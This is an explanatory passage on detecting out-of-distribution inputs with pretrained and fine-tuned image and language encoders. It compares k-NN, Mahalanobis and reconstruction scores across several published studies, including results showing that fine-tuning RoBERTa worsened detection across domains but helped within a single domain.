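Designers often fine-tune a pretrained model because they need a classifier for their own classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included such models in their comparison of 22 scores. They also used CLIP, rather than judgment by hand, to decide how novel each test dataset was. They measured the distance between its CLIP embeddings and those of the known data, then sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups. House numbers were in the middle group when the known data was CIFAR and in the far group when it was TinyImageNet. They warn that CLIP may misjudge small industrial defects and fine distinctions, such as those between aircraft variants.

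NNGuide was repeatedly among the best scores on the VGG-13 networks, for both near and far data. On the fine-tuned transformers, it was one of several good scores for near data, while the reconstruction scores did best mainly on the middle and far groups. A reconstruction score keeps only the main directions of the known embeddings, rebuilds the new embedding from them and measures the distance between the rebuilt embedding and the original. If the known embeddings vary only along the first axis and have a mean of 0, the point (3, 0.1) has an error of 0.1 and the point (1, 2) has an error of 2.

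Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the fine-tuned transformers, which collapsed less, still carried detail from pretraining. Fine-tuning an encoder to recognize a few classes need not erase everything else it learned, so a novel image can stand out along directions that the known classes hardly use. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions more weight than a plain neighbor distance does. But Müller and Hein's normalized version of it improved on the unnormalized one in only 61% of the transformer comparisons, against 93% for VGG-13. On a separate collection of 47 ImageNet models, the normalized version was the best single score in 34% of the comparisons, more often than any other score.

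### Text from another domain

Language models allow a cleaner test of fine-tuning, because researchers can score the same encoder before and after fine-tuning. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposes fine-tuning with a supervised contrastive loss that enforces a margin between classes, and reports that it greatly outperforms standard supervised contrastive losses. The paper claims to be the first to use supervised contrastive learning for OOD detection, although the labeled version of CSI did so for images in 2020.

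Uppaal and colleagues tested whether such fine-tuning is needed. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and took its output at the start-of-text position as the embedding of the whole text. The known data were posts from 20 online newsgroups. The seven novel datasets included movie reviews, image captions and requests to a virtual assistant. They scored each text by its k-NN distance on normalized embeddings and by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The table averages their FPR95 figures, in percent, over the seven datasets:

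| Fine-tuning on the known posts | k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| Margin-based contrastive method | 61.3 | 15.5 |

The unadapted model made no errors at this threshold on six of the seven datasets, with either score. Every kind of fine-tuning made detection much worse. Adding SupCon to cross-entropy barely changed the results, and the margin-based method gave the best fine-tuned result with one score and the worst with the other. A contrastive loss that separates classes does not necessarily produce embeddings that work well with nearest-neighbor distance.

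Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the embeddings cluster. Before fine-tuning, texts from one domain form a single cluster, far from texts of other domains. Fine-tuning splits the known cluster into one cluster per class, and novel texts then fall in the gaps between them, closer to the known data than before. Detection got steadily worse during fine-tuning while classification improved, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. A system that can run two encoders could avoid this compromise by using the original model for detection and a fine-tuned copy for classification.

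The near-perfect scores probably reflect the test as much as the model. A newsgroup post differs from an image caption in length, style and format as well as in topic, so a detector can succeed without recognizing any change of subject. In another test, the known data were IMDB movie reviews and the novel data were SST-2, which also consists of movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The frozen model's Mahalanobis score accepted only 0.4% of the SST-2 reviews as known, compared with 61.8% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. If the designer wants a sentiment classifier for movie reviews in general, rejecting them is a mistake, and the fine-tuned model does better by accepting more of them.

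### New classes within one domain

The result reverses when known and novel texts come from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news articles into known and novel categories. The frozen model had an AUROC of 81.6% with k-NN and 55.0% with Mahalanobis distance, close to chance. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised these to 92.5% and 87.7%. The frozen model places both groups in one domain cluster with little separation between them, and fine-tuning on the labels teaches it which differences between articles matter.

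This test can't show whether a contrastive loss helps more than cross-entropy. The published results for the two losses are identical to three decimal places in all eight columns, which looks like a copying error.

Training has a similar advantage with images. Reiss and Hoshen treated nine CIFAR-10 classes together as known, without labels, and the tenth as novel. Frozen, normalized features with neighbor scoring reached an average AUROC of 80.4%, slightly above CSI's 79.0%. PANDA reached only 78.5%, because pulling nine classes towards one center does not make them compact. The mean-shifted contrastive loss, which relies less on a single compact group, reached 85.3%. It improved on the frozen features by 4.9 points, compared with 1.4 points when only one class was known. Contrastive training on the known data therefore still helped in this harder setting, once it no longer destroyed the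 pretrained features.

Some differences are too small for either approach. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applies the mean-shifted loss to videos of children's ear examinations. Normal and abnormal ears look so alike that their embeddings stayed close together even after training.
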